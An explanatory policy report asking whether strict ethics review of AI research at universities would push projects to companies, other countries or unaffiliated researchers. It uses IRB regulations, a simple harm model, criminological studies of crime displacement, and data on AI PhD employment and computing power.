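# Displacement of AI research by strict review

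## What does it mean for strict review to displace research?

Universities in many countries require researchers to get a committee's approval before experimenting on people. The committee can refuse the project, delay it or require changes. Some critics of artificial intelligence research want universities to require similar approval for far more of it, including work with no human participants. A common reply is that researchers would move the work to companies or other countries, or do it at home with their own money, and that nobody would oversee it. If this is right, strict review could leave the world no safer and less well informed.

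Under strict review, a committee must approve much or all of a field's work in advance and can refuse, delay or alter a project. Strict review displaces a project when someone does it in a setting with less review, but would have done it in the reviewed setting if the review there had been lighter. The amount of research that can be displaced depends on what existing committees cover, and in AI they cover little.

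### What an IRB reviews, and when

In the United States the committee is an institutional review board, or IRB; elsewhere it is usually a research ethics committee. Committees of this sort have had the power to turn research down since the 1960s, as Kherroubi Garcia noted in *Looking before we leap* (2023), and most institutions set them up with medical research in mind. The main American regulation is the Common Rule, so called because many federal agencies share it. The 2017 terms in OHRP's *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) for the Protection of Human Subjects* list seventeen, among them the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense. (OHRP is the Office for Human Research Protections, the part of the Department of Health and Human Services, or HHS, that oversees the system.)

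HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires an institutional review board (IRB) to have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. The board can approve a study, require changes or disapprove it by a majority vote of the members present. For some low-risk studies, a single experienced reviewer can act alone but cannot disapprove the study.

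Whether a study must go to the committee depends on three things, the first of which is who funds it. The Common Rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, in the country or abroad, so a study that a professor pays for with a private gift may not be covered. Many universities used to apply the rule to such studies voluntarily. Each university that does federally funded research on people files a written promise to follow the Common Rule, called the Federalwide Assurance, and for years the form had a box that extended the promise to all such research, whoever paid for it. Kelly (2024) explained in *Reporting to OHRP* that checking the box allowed OHRP to investigate studies with no federal money in them. OHRP announced in its *July Newsletter* (2025) that it planned to drop the box. The revised version, OHRP's *FWA Form to 2029*, came into use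 in March 2026 and covers only research that a Common Rule agency conducts or supports. A university may still choose to send its privately funded studies to the IRB, and some states have their own laws, but OHRP no longer has authority over those studies.

The work must also be research, which the regulation defines as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Testing and evaluation count if they are designed to do that. On the usual reading, a hospital that checks whether a new rota shortens its own waiting times is not doing research.

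The last condition is a human subject, meaning a living individual about whom the investigator obtains information by intervening or interacting, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. The word "about" matters for AI because a study can involve people and still be about an algorithm. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) reported that IRBs such as the one at Stanford, where the team worked, treat a study whose topic is an algorithm as falling outside human subjects research, and concluded that most AI research therefore escapes IRB review. For example, a study that makes a language model better at writing malware, without recruiting anyone or collecting anyone's private data, has no human subjects and so falls outside IRB review.

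Many studies that involve people are also exempt. Surveys and interviews are mostly exempt if the investigator records the answers without names. Secondary research on publicly available data is exempt, and much machine learning uses such data. "Benign behavioral interventions" with consenting adults, meaning brief and harmless ones such as an online game, are exempt unless the investigator deceives participants who haven't agreed beforehand to be misled.

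An IRB is also limited in what it may consider. It weighs the risks to participants against the benefits to them and the value of the knowledge, but HHS instructs that it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". This rule presumably exists to stop members from vetoing a study because they dislike the policies its findings might support, which is a decent reason. In AI research, however, it excludes most of the harms people worry about. The malware paper would raise no concern under this rule because it harms no participants, and any damage it does comes later, to other people.

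These gaps have narrowed slightly. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, described IRBs as historically rare in computer science but becoming more embedded there, partly because AI work now overlaps with psychology and neuroscience, which have long had them. This brings more studies with participants or personal data under committee review, but the malware paper still falls outside it.

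### Four things that can happen to a project

Take an invented case. A political scientist at an American university wants to know how far a chatbot can change people's political views. She plans to recruit 2,000 adults online and ask each of them to rate a carbon tax from 0 to 100. Each then spends ten minutes talking with a chatbot that her team has told to argue for the other side, and rates the tax again, once straight away and once a month later. She would like participants to believe that they are talking to a person, because people may resist an argument more when they know a machine is making it. (The design is not far-fetched: researchers from the University of Zurich posted undisclosed AI-written arguments on a Reddit debating forum in 2024 and 2025.)

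With a federal grant, this is plainly research on human subjects. A ten-minute chat might be exempt as a benign intervention, but the deception removes the exemption unless participants have agreed to be misled, so the study goes to the IRB. The members would look at consent, what the team tells participants afterwards, and who can see the transcripts, and would probably approve some version of the study. Their remit doesn't cover whether a campaign might later use her best-performing prompt on a million voters.

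Now suppose her university adopts strict review. A new committee must approve every AI project, whoever funds it, and is allowed to consider how the research could be misused. The committee takes five months to review her application, tells her to disclose the chatbot, and forbids her to publish the prompts.

A researcher whose review committee requires changes to a study may accept them and run the altered study, which is compliance. She may give up, and if nobody else does the study either, the result is deterrence, which removes both the study's risk and the knowledge it would have produced. Or she or someone else may do the study somewhere with less review, which is displacement. If a former student at a start-up takes up the idea because the university version never appeared, the committee has displaced the work even though no researcher has moved.

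The remaining possibility is easy to confuse with displacement. A company that sells chatbots may have been measuring their persuasiveness all along, without a committee and for reasons unrelated to the professor. Her university's rules did not cause that work and could not have stopped it. To an outsider, the company's test looks the same as the former student's, because in both cases a private firm studies a few thousand conversations without an IRB. The two differ in what would have happened under lighter review, which nobody can observe directly. People who argue that review drives AI research underground often point to the large amount of unreviewed work in industry. That is evidence of how much work review never covered, but very weak evidence of how much it displaced.

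### The exits

At a university, many people know about the project before it starts. The committee has the full protocol, the IRB office keeps a file, and a federal funder must have certification of approval before the research begins. Any of them can stop it, and the IRB can also suspend a study already running.

The study can move to a company if the professor takes a job at a chatbot developer or persuades the developer to run the test on its own users. Without federal support for the study, the Common Rule does not apply. She could also keep her post and let the company collect the data. Under HHS guidance on assurances, a university is engaged in research when its employees or agents obtain data by interacting with participants, obtain identifiable private information or obtain consent. If the company's staff do all of that and send her a table without names, her university is probably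 not engaged. A strict committee could write a wider definition into its own policy, but it would first have to learn that the collaboration existed. The people who know about the test in advance are the product team, perhaps the company's lawyers and, in some firms, an internal ethics committee. Kherroubi Garcia describes corporate committees as often better resourced than academic ones, and also opaque about how they decide. Only the company's managers can stop the test beforehand. Outsiders may hear of it if the firm publishes, as they did with Facebook's experiment on its users' emotions. The journal attached an expression of concern to that study after the experiment was over.

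A researcher can move a study to another country by passing the design to a colleague at a university that requires no approval, or much less. The Common Rule still applies abroad if the study has US federal funding, though an agency head may accept foreign procedures that give at least equivalent protection. Private funding leaves this route open. The colleague and the colleague's department know about the study, but a local regulator may not. The researcher's own university will know only if she tells it or its staff take part, and it can discipline her but has no power over the foreign team. Using this route to do research in a poorer country that the researchers' own country would bar or restrict is called ethics dumping.

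**Out of any institution.** A doctoral student on the project leaves the programme and runs the study from home, using a commercial model and a recruitment website. HHS treats students as agents of a university only while they perform activities the institution has designated or act on its behalf. Someone with no affiliation comes under a university's assurance by collaborating with that university and signing an agreement, and this student has no reason to do either. Possibly nobody else knows about the study before it starts. The model's provider and the recruitment site could each close an account if they noticed a breach of their terms, but the student hasn't asked either to approve the study. The participants could complain if they found out they had been in an experiment.

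**Relabelling** means calling a study product testing, evaluation or quality improvement so that research rules do not apply. The professor stays at the university and calls her project an evaluation of which version of its civic-education chatbot works best. This is easier than any other way of avoiding review because only a heading on a form has to change, but it is also the weakest legally. An evaluation that aims at generalizable knowledge is still research under the Common Rule, so the new name should not help her if she means to publish. However, the researcher is often the first person to decide whether to ask the IRB, so the study may never reach it. Her colleagues know what the study is, and the IRB could stop it if one of them mentioned it.

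Some relabelling is honest confusion. OHRP reviewed the questions people emailed it between 2020 and 2024, and its *February/March Newsletter* (2026) lists "When is IRB approval required?" as a common one. Not every dispute over a label involves displacement, either. Kherroubi Garcia recounts that a nonprofit had its mental-health supporters use ChatGPT to write replies faster, and that the founder then claimed the experiment was exempt from informed consent. That may have been a bad reading of the rules, but the case would count as displacement only if somebody would otherwise have run the experiment with committee review.

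### What the evidence has to settle

The argument about displacement depends on what share of the work covered by review moves because of it, and on how much a project's risk changes once it moves. In the student's case the risk very likely rises, since fewer people are watching, but it need not rise everywhere. A company might guard the persuasive prompts more closely than a university would and never publish them, though it might also put them straight into a product. People who say "it will just go elsewhere" could mean that a large share of the work moves at little extra risk or that a small share moves at great extra risk, and these are different problems.

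For AI, nobody can yet measure either quantity directly, because most universities have no general system of prior review for AI research that could displace anything. Bernstein and colleagues found in 2021 that few organisations required ethics review of AI research. Their own scheme at Stanford, which made review a condition of certain grants, was an exception. Four years later, *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) still described universities across the world as trying to turn broad AI principles into review procedures. It adds that the European Union's AI Act does not directly cover scientific research. At the Oxford workshop it reports on, some participants feared that committees would in future be disproportionately strict with AI projects because the technology is new. The closest thing to field-wide review was at the NeurIPS conference, which in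 2020 began to require a statement of broader impact with every paper. Prunkl and colleagues recount that the organisers sent 13 submissions to ethics advisers and rejected four, but the research in those submissions was already finished.

American practice has, if anything, been loosening. Report on Research Compliance's *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP* (2026) describes a group, mostly former members of a federal advisory committee that HHS had dissolved, who were drafting a lighter approval route for low-risk studies outside the Common Rule. One reason was that IRB staff were burning out under a growing workload. A university that introduced strict review of AI research would be going against this trend. Any claim about where its researchers would then go is mainly a prediction, and has to rely on what happened in other fields when their rules tightened.

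## When would displacement cancel the benefit of review?

Strict review can make a university's research safer and still increase the total harm from AI research, if enough projects leave the university and become much more dangerous elsewhere. A simple algebraic model shows how these two quantities trade off. The model was made for this report, not taken from a published study, and its numbers are illustrative.

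### The break-even point

Suppose a university has 100 AI projects that a new committee must approve. Assume for now that, without review, each project would cause one unit of expected harm, for a total of 100 units. (Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up.)

Once review begins, a share *c* of the projects stay at the university and do what the committee asks. Researchers abandon a share *a* for good, and review displaces the rest, *m*, so c + a + m = 1.

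One unit is the expected harm a project would cause in the university without review. If compliance cuts that harm by a fraction *e*, a complying project causes 1 − e units. An abandoned project causes none. A project that moves causes *k* units, where k is its relative hazard. If k is 2, the move has doubled the harm.

Average harm per project is therefore 1 without review and c(1 − e) + mk with it. Because c + a + m = 1, review lowers total harm only if

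c(1 − e) + mk < c + a + m

Subtracting c and m from both sides and rearranging gives

a + ce > m(k − 1)

The left side is the harm that review removes, through abandonment and through safer conduct. The right side is the extra harm that projects cause because they moved. They are equal when

k = 1 + (a + ce)/m

This is the break-even hazard. If projects that move are more dangerous than this, review does more harm than good.

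Suppose compliance makes a project 30% safer, so e = 0.3. If 70 of the 100 projects comply, 10 are abandoned, and 20 move, the break-even hazard is 1 + (0.1 + 0.21)/0.2, or 2.55, so the university's rules do net harm only if moving makes projects more than two and a half times as dangerous. If 40 comply, 10 are abandoned, and 50 move, the break-even hazard is 1 + (0.1 + 0.12)/0.5, or 1.44, so a committee that drives out half its projects can do net harm even if moving makes them only moderately more dangerous.

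| Relative hazard after moving (k) | Total harm if 20 projects move | Total harm if 50 projects move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59 | 53 |
| 1 | 69 | 78 |
| 1.5 | 79 | 103 |
| 2 | 89 | 128 |
| 3 | 109 | 178 |

*Units of harm from 100 projects, which would cause 100 units without review.*

When k is 1, moving a project doesn't change its hazard, so displacement can reduce the benefit of review but cannot raise total harm above its level without review, however many projects leave. If the 20 projects that moved had stayed and complied, total harm would have been 63 units instead of 69. With 50 movers it is 78 units, still lower than without review. Opponents of review therefore need to show both that work would move and that moving would make it sufficiently more dangerous. Relabelling is probably the form of displacement with k closest to 1, because little changes except the name.

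k could be below 1 at a company that guards its results closely. In the table's top row, the university that loses half its projects ends up with less total harm than the one that loses a fifth, because a project causes 0.5 units of harm if it moves and 0.7 if it stays and complies.

The assumption that all projects are equally hazardous is unlikely to be true. A committee that does its job will obstruct the dangerous projects most, and those may be the ones that leave. If the 20 projects that move were each twice as hazardous as the others before moving, the break-even hazard would fall from 2.55 to about 1.8. But the people who leave may mostly be running harmless studies and be tired of waiting five months for permission. If their projects were half as hazardous as the rest, the break-even hazard would rise to 4.1.

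### The universities' share of the hazard

The calculation so far covers only projects that a university committee could review. Companies build most of the leading AI models, so universities may account for a small share of the field's total hazard. Suppose that share is 10%, which is a guess. With 20 projects moving and k at 1.5, review cuts the harm from university projects by 21%, or about 2% of the whole field's harm. With 50 moving, it raises the harm from university projects by 3%, or 0.3% of the field's.

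The universities' share doesn't affect whether review helps or hurts, but it limits how much review can do either. Even a committee that made every university project harmless and drove none away would leave 90% of the hazard in place. This weakens both the case for strict review and the warning that displacement would make it a disaster. If the direct effect is only a couple of per cent, effects that the model omits could easily be larger.

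### What the model leaves out

The formula's most serious omission is the value of the research. It counts abandonment as pure gain, so a committee slow enough to make everyone give up would score perfectly. But some research prevents harm. For example, a team might test whether people can trick commercial chatbots into writing malware, so that developers can fix the weakness. Because the team has to produce working attacks, a committee could reasonably find the project alarming, and could delay it until the team loses interest.

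With 20 projects moving and k at 1.5, review prevents 21 units of harm. That benefit disappears if the 10 abandoned projects would each have prevented more than 2.1 units of harm elsewhere. Some safety projects are surely worth much more than that and many are worth nothing, and a committee will find it hard to tell them apart in advance. Projects that move can also lose their value if a company keeps the findings to itself.

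The model also treats k as fixed, although it depends on how quickly someone notices a problem. Suppose a study harms its participants at a steady rate until someone stops it. At a university, where participants have an office to complain to, stopping it might take two months. If a former student runs the study from home and stopping it takes six months, the harm triples. So k would be 3, above the break-even hazard in both worked cases, even though the student is as careful as the university team.

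Slow detection also distorts the evidence about whether review works. When 50 projects move and k is 1.5, harm inside the university falls from 100 units to 28. The university could accurately report a 72% reduction even though total harm had risen by 3%. To detect that rise, somebody would have to measure harm where the projects went.

### How criminologists look for displacement

Criminologists have dealt with this problem for decades, because extra police on one street may send thieves to the next. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police departments, recommends counting crimes before and after in at least three places: the area that police targeted, the area to which crime would most plausibly move, and a control area that shows what would have happened anyway. In its invented example, crime falls from 200 to 100 in the targeted area but rises from 100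 to 150 in a neighbouring one, so displacement cancels half of the gain.

Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson devised the weighted displacement quotient to measure this. As the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 51* explains, the calculation first divides crime in the targeted and neighbouring areas by crime in the control area, to remove general trends. It then divides the change in the neighbouring area's ratio by the change in the targeted area's ratio. If crime in the control area stayed level, the example above gives −0.5. A positive quotient means that crime fell in the neighbouring area too. A quotient below −1 means that displacement outweighed the gain, which the Center describes as possible in theory but unlikely.

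A quotient of −1 is the break-even point in the model of review. If 20 projects move and k is 1.5, harm falls by 51 units inside the university and rises by 30 outside, a quotient of about −0.6. If 50 move, harm falls by 72 and rises by 75, a quotient of −1.04. The criminologists' quotient usually counts crimes without weighing how serious they are, so it would miss a shift from many thefts to a few armed robberies. In the model, k accounts for this difference in harm per project. Criminologists call displacement "malign" if it makes matters worse and "benign" if the displaced crime does less harm than the original (Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, *Defining Displacement*).

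### What they found

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) is the best-known review of the evidence. It covers situational crime prevention, which makes crime harder or riskier by changing a place or target, for example by adding locks or redesigning a tram stop. Of more than 200 evaluations, 102 allowed some check for displacement. Many allowed checks for several types, such as a move to another place, time or kind of crime, so there were 574 checks in all.

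Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks. In 27%, crime also fell in places or at times that the project hadn't targeted, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. For 13 of the studies, Guerette and Bowers could compare displacement to other places with the project's gains, and when crime did move, the increase tended to be smaller than the gain.

The 26% figure can't stand in for m, because it is the share of checks in which some displacement showed up and doesn't measure what share of the crime moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing explains that two reviewers independently recorded whether each piece of evidence was "consistent with" displacement, and it cautions that many of the underlying studies had weak designs. Coverage is also uneven. According to the Center's *The Evidence on Displacement*, 47% of the checks concerned movement from place to place, and displacement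 appeared in 23% of those. Only 5% concerned movement to another time, and displacement appeared in 36% of those.

In *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, Clarke and Weisburd proposed that benefits spread because offenders stay away even from places where nothing has changed. They suggested that offenders are unsure how far the extra risk extends and exaggerate how much less rewarding the crimes have become.

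Later work on policing mostly agrees. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies of extra policing in small high-crime areas, 27 of them randomized. Crime in the surrounding streets was more likely to fall than to rise. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (Carvalho and Guerra, 2025) studied 3,423 surprise police roadblocks in the Brazilian city of Fortaleza, each lasting five or six hours. A typical roadblock cut violent crime in its immediate area by 35%. Violent crime there rose by 6% just after the police left, but then stayed lower long enough to cancel the rise. Violent crime didn't increase in the blocks up to 1.5 km away.

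The main contrary evidence comes from Bogotá. In *Place-based interventions at scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) worked with the city to assign 1,919 streets at random to extra policing, better services such as lighting and clean-up, both or neither. The police nearly doubled their patrols on 756 streets for eight months. Crime records for every street in the city allowed the researchers to look for small changes on nearly 78,000 others within 250 metres. Their best estimate was that the streets receiving extra attention had about 100 fewer crimes and the city as a whole had about 800 more, a rise of 2%. Neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero, so the study doesn't show that the programme backfired. It does make a large benefit unlikely, because the version published in 2021 rules out a total reduction of more than 2%.

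Blattman and colleagues also criticised earlier studies of high-crime streets. The median study had fewer than 30 such places in each group, and some looked for displacement only a block or two away. Studies like these will probably miss displaced crime if it spreads thinly over thousands of streets. This objection is strong, and it is even stronger for AI research, which can move to another continent.

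### Do researchers behave like burglars?

In Bogotá the type of crime made a difference. Blattman and colleagues estimated that, on targeted and nearby streets combined, property crimes rose by 990 and violent crimes fell by 177. Neither change was significant alone, but the difference between them was. They think a thief who finds police on one street still wants money and goes elsewhere, whereas someone stopped from starting a fight may no longer want one an hour later. They also cite a study in Mexico, where drug trafficking moved to neighbouring municipalities when enforcement increased, and an experiment in India, where drunk drivers took other roads to avoid checkpoints.

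Research resembles theft in this respect. The political scientist with the persuasion study has probably wanted to run it for years, has built a career on related questions, and will still want to run it after the committee refuses. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says displacement is more likely when people are strongly motivated, know the alternatives, and have opportunities nearby. An AI researcher at a large university often meets all three conditions, with former students at companies who would gladly take the project. The average figures from criminology therefore probably understate how readily such a researcher would move the work elsewhere.

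Other researchers seem more like the casual shoplifter, who won't travel to a distant supermarket when the local one improves its security. A doctoral student with a small side project may simply choose another topic. Even a determined professor would give up a salary, students and perhaps tenure by leaving, while a burglar loses nothing comparable by moving to the next street. The Center describes a crackdown on street prostitution in London that left little sign of the women moving elsewhere. Many had taken up the work because it was easy money, and they stopped when it became harder. So m could vary a lot within a department and be highest among people with the best outside offers.

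Some criminologists define displacement more narrowly. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing uses the word only when offenders change what they do in order to keep offending, and calls it replacement when new offenders take over from those who have stopped. Here, m includes both. Replacement may be common in AI research because several groups often work on the same idea, and if one drops it, another may publish it within months. Some projects that look abandoned from inside the university would then belong in m, which lowers the break-even hazard. But if the other group would have done the work anyway, the abandoned project was a duplicate, and dropping it removed little harm.

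It's harder to say whether the benefits of review would spread. The roadblocks in Fortaleza appeared without warning, and Carvalho and Guerra think the uncertainty may have been crucial in limiting displacement. A university's rules, by contrast, are written down, so anyone can find out exactly where they stop applying. A researcher at a company is unlikely to hold back for fear of a committee that has no power over her. She might still have learned careful habits as a student, or want a record that a university would respect if she returned. Even a slight effect would matter. If universities account for 10% of the hazard and their rules made the other 90% just 3% safer, the field's total harm would fall by 2.7%, more than the 2.1% that review prevents directly when 20 projects move and k is 1.5. But no criminological study can show that these habits would spread.

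The comparison with crime is weakest on measurement. Police record crimes on both sides of the boundary, and Blattman and colleagues also surveyed about 24,000 residents to find unreported crimes. Even so, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that its figures for displacement may be too low, because offenders sometimes move to jurisdictions that supply no data or switch to crimes that are harder to detect. Most places an AI research project could move to are similarly hard to observe. There is no register of experiments inside companies or in people's homes, so a study of displacement could compare a university's research before and after strict review but would have no matching data for the places projects went.

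## Does review drive AI researchers from universities to companies?

Nobody keeps a record of AI projects that leave universities, but there are good counts of where AI researchers work and who builds AI models. Companies now employ most new AI PhDs and build nearly all the best-known models, and neither was true in 2010. People who study the change explain it mainly by computing power, money and data. It is harder to tell whether ethics review has contributed, because most of them didn't look at its effect.

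### Models and papers

Companies built 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, or 91.6%, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Universities built one alone and five jointly with companies, and other organisations built two. The research institute Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand for advancing the state of the art, being historically important or being highly cited. The list is therefore not a complete count, but it is wider than the "frontier", the few most capable systems.

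The pattern is nearly reversed for papers. Stanford HAI found that universities produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 and companies 11.5%, excluding papers with no known author affiliation. Companies' share of the most cited work has shrunk, from 19 of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2022 to six of the 100 most cited of 2024.

The model of review is based on the assumption that universities account for 10% of the field's hazard, but their share depends heavily on how hazard is measured. It is about 1% if hazard is proportional to the number of notable models, or 6% with joint models included, and 68% if hazard is proportional to the number of papers. In the case where 20 of 100 projects move and become one and a half times as dangerous, review cut the harm from university projects by 21%. That would be 0.2% of the whole field's harm if universities' share is 1%, and 14% if it is 68%.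 Neither measure is good, since most papers are harmless and some of the harmful ones involve no notable model. The low figure is probably nearer the truth for dangers that come from building very capable systems, but universities may matter a good deal more for papers on writing malware or changing people's votes.

### Where new PhDs go

The index also reports the first jobs of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada, using the Computing Research Association's annual Taulbee Survey.

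| Year | New AI PhDs in the three sectors | To industry | To academia | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 154 | 76 | 72 | 49% |
| 2020 | 219 | 153 | 61 | 70% |
| 2022 | 362 | 280 | 79 | 77% |
| 2023 | 388 | 278 | 103 | 72% |
| 2024 | 442 | 288 | 145 | 65% |

*The three sectors are industry, academia and government. Counts are from Stanford HAI; the percentages follow from them.*

People often say that about 70% of new AI PhDs join companies. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) takes this figure from work by Ahmed and colleagues. It fits 2020 well but is too low for 2022 and slightly too high now. In 2024, industry's share was 62.75% when the total included graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation.

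Summaries of the 2026 index are right that new PhDs have turned towards academia. Between 2022 and 2024 the yearly total rose by 80, and 66 of the extra graduates took academic jobs. But Stanford HAI confusingly states, in both the chapter's highlights and the online edition, *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), that the share going to industry "has stayed flat". Only the number going to industry stayed flat, at 280 and then 288, while the share fell by 12 percentage points.

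Stanford HAI thinks the shift challenges the idea of a "brain drain" from universities. That seems too strong when nearly two in three graduates still join companies. The survey also records only first jobs, so it misses professors and postdoctoral researchers who move to companies later. Houssard reports that Jurowetzki and colleagues found a growing number of researchers moving from universities to companies. But a count of moves can't show whether people left for more computing power or to avoid review committees.

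### Computing power, pay, data and time

Almost no university can buy enough computing power to train a large model. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) looked at who had built 650 notable models. It counted a model as large-scale if the computing power used to train it was in the top quarter for models of its time. University labs built about 65% of the large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams made up only of company researchers were building around 81%.

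They also compared the hardware reported in 2,333 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference. Teams with a company affiliation reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams' hardware, and about 30% of the company teams had better equipment than the best academic set-ups. A third test covered about 1.2 million papers in 25 branches of machine learning between 2012 and 2021. Where terms such as "GPU" (the chip that does most AI computing) became 10% more common in a topic's abstracts, the share of papers by purely academic teams fell by 1.73%, and by 2.76% in research on language models. These are correlations, and some of the effect may run the other way, because companies that enter a topic bring powerful hardware with them.

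Besiroglu and colleagues note that Chinese research organisations built a notable fraction of the large models developed outside industry, and that Chinese government-sponsored labs get unrivalled funding and computing power to build them. This is partial evidence that a lack of computing power holds back universities and public labs, since one would expect such labs to build large models when a government supplies it.

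Besiroglu and colleagues explain the divide by pointing to scarce academic funding, the specialist engineers that large clusters need, and technology companies' cheap access to their own data centres. They also say that academics have more varied interests, many of which don't need much computing. They don't include ethics review among their explanations.

In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, Allen and Taufer (2026) cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The US National Science Foundation funded 26% of proposals before the 2025 financial year and 19% in that year. Allen and Taufer argue that time is as scarce as money, because researchers spend so much of it applying for grants and then managing them. They list compliance among the tasks that follow an award, along with budgets, staffing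 and reports. Compliance presumably includes ethics approval, but they don't single it out.

Pay and data are hard to separate from computing power, because a job at a large AI company usually brings all three. Besiroglu and colleagues list salaries, computing resources and access to private datasets as ways firms attract academics. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise explain the shift to industry by private laboratories' privileged access to data, computing power and engineering talent. They also count drafting ethics proposals among many researchers' most time-consuming and least rewarding duties, and they think review systems struggle to keep pace with AI. But they present the paperwork as a chore AI could lighten, and don't offer it as a reason for the shift.

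None of these authors includes ethics review among their explanations. If it were a major cause, they would probably have mentioned it, but it could still be a minor one. Besiroglu and colleagues worked from models and papers, and Allen and Taufer, like Chesterman and Loy, wrote essays. None of them asked people who had left a university whether a committee had anything to do with it.

Houssard cites Raimbault's research on synthetic biology in France, where 40% of the PhD students at one highly industrialised laboratory went into industry. The rate in AI was about 70%, although most AI researchers need no prior approval for their work, while biologists who engineer organisms generally need safety approval before they start. If prior approval strongly pushed researchers into industry, one would expect the biologists to have the higher rate. However, a single laboratory proves very little,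 and the two fields differ in many other ways.

### How AI safety researchers rank ethics approval

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked researchers about ethics review as part of a study of what stops people from doing research with human participants. That is a different question from why researchers leave universities, but the answers give some idea of how heavy the burden of review feels.

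Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17. They found most of them through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI. Of the 93, 66 worked or studied at universities, 18 at non-profits, seven in companies and two in government. Each rated how severely 12 possible barriers had affected their ability to do human research, on a scale they report as running from 0 (not impactful) to 4 (highly impactful). The table gives the average ratings, with a separate column for the 32 technical researchers, who do work such as training and evaluating models.

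| Barrier | All respondents | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Lack of access to participants | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Lack of collaborators or advisers | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about how to do human studies | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Preference for existing data | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Preference to leave human research to others | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Doubt that the methods fit the research | 1.3 | 1.4 |
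| Doubt that human studies are robust or useful | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Difficulty with ethics compliance | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Worry about acceptance by usual publications | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Worry about career | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Ethics compliance ties for tenth place out of 12. Lack of time scored more than two and a half times as high.

The two may overlap, though, since a researcher who waits three months for a committee could reasonably report the problem as lack of time. One interviewee told Bo and colleagues that approval delays can break the continuity of a project. The score of 1.0 also describes the present system, in which many studies are exempt. A committee that took five months over every AI project would surely score higher.

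Ethics compliance was also one of only three barriers on which the disciplines differed significantly. Technical researchers rated it 1.6, while sociotechnical researchers, who include psychologists and people who study how humans use computers, rated it 0.67 despite doing far more human research. Practice probably explains much of the difference, because experienced applicants know what the committee wants and newcomers have to learn the whole procedure for one experiment. Selection could also contribute, if people who couldn't stand the process gave up human research early on. Bo and colleagues recommend accessible guidance for technical researchers, so that approval doesn't become a serious barrier to entry.

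Many of the other obstacles had nothing to do with committees. Respondents in every discipline valued research with human participants more than they practised it, and some had supervisors who opposed it. One theorist feared that colleagues would think she was only there because she was a woman, doing "'woman' research". Technical researchers also saw less value in these methods than sociotechnical researchers did. Bo and colleagues asked everyone to rate ways of studying four risks, from programmers losing their skills to human extinction. For serious risks that already exist, sociotechnical researchers rated methods with human participants about 0.74 points more useful than those without, on a five-point scale. Among technical researchers, that preference was 0.32 points smaller.

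Cost has the same effect. After losing a grant, one interviewee abandoned a study of how people interact with AI that would have cost an estimated $300,000. Another estimated that a computational paper costs under $1,000, and described a colleague with a large human study who wanted to go back to building benchmarks (standard tests for models) because a few months' work would give a good result.

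That colleague's wish suggests an exit that is easier than joining a company. The political scientist who wants to test a persuasive chatbot on 2,000 adults could instead have it argue with a second language model playing a voter. She would spend very little, and the IRB would have nothing to review because the study would have no human subjects. She would also keep her job, so nobody would count her as having left. The simulated study would put no participants at risk, but it might be wrong about how real voters react. Bo and colleagues warn that such simulations save time and money but may miss the harm that researchers set out to measure. In the model of review, this is mostly an abandoned project, and the loss is the knowledge that the original study would have produced.

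The survey is poorly suited to detecting whether strict committees drove AI researchers into companies, because its sample contains only seven people from industry. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they under-represented industry researchers. The interviewees had also volunteered, and probably liked human research more than most of the field does.

### Work that comes to universities because they have committees

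Review can also attract research. Three people interviewed by Bo and colleagues, two at non-profits and one at a company, found that their organisations' lack of a formal ethics review system made human research harder, especially when it was risky. An organisation without a committee has nobody to tell it whether a risky design is acceptable, and may struggle to satisfy partners or journals that expect approval.

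One of the three, a policy manager at a non-profit research organisation in Europe, deals with this by funding fellowships for university students. The students do the human research under their universities' ethics oversight, and the non-profit gets evidence it could not easily produce itself. The manager thinks that universities are the best place for such work, partly because they are more neutral, and that companies have a business reason to make their models look robust.

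This is displacement in reverse, since work moves into a reviewed setting because of the review. It is one organisation's arrangement, and nobody knows how common it is. But a university known for slow and unpredictable committees would presumably lose this work too, even if none of its own researchers left. The non-profit could then drop the study or run it without a committee.

### Looking for review in the job figures

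In January 2017 the US government published a revised Common Rule that exempted benign behavioral interventions, which lightened review for many online experiments. Universities had to follow the new version from January 2019. Industry's share of new AI PhDs was 68% in 2018 and 77% in 2022, so lighter review didn't stop the outflow. The share then fell, with no comparable rule change to explain it. This timing is weak evidence, because most AI PhDs never needed an IRB's approval, but for the same reason review can't have pushed many of them out.

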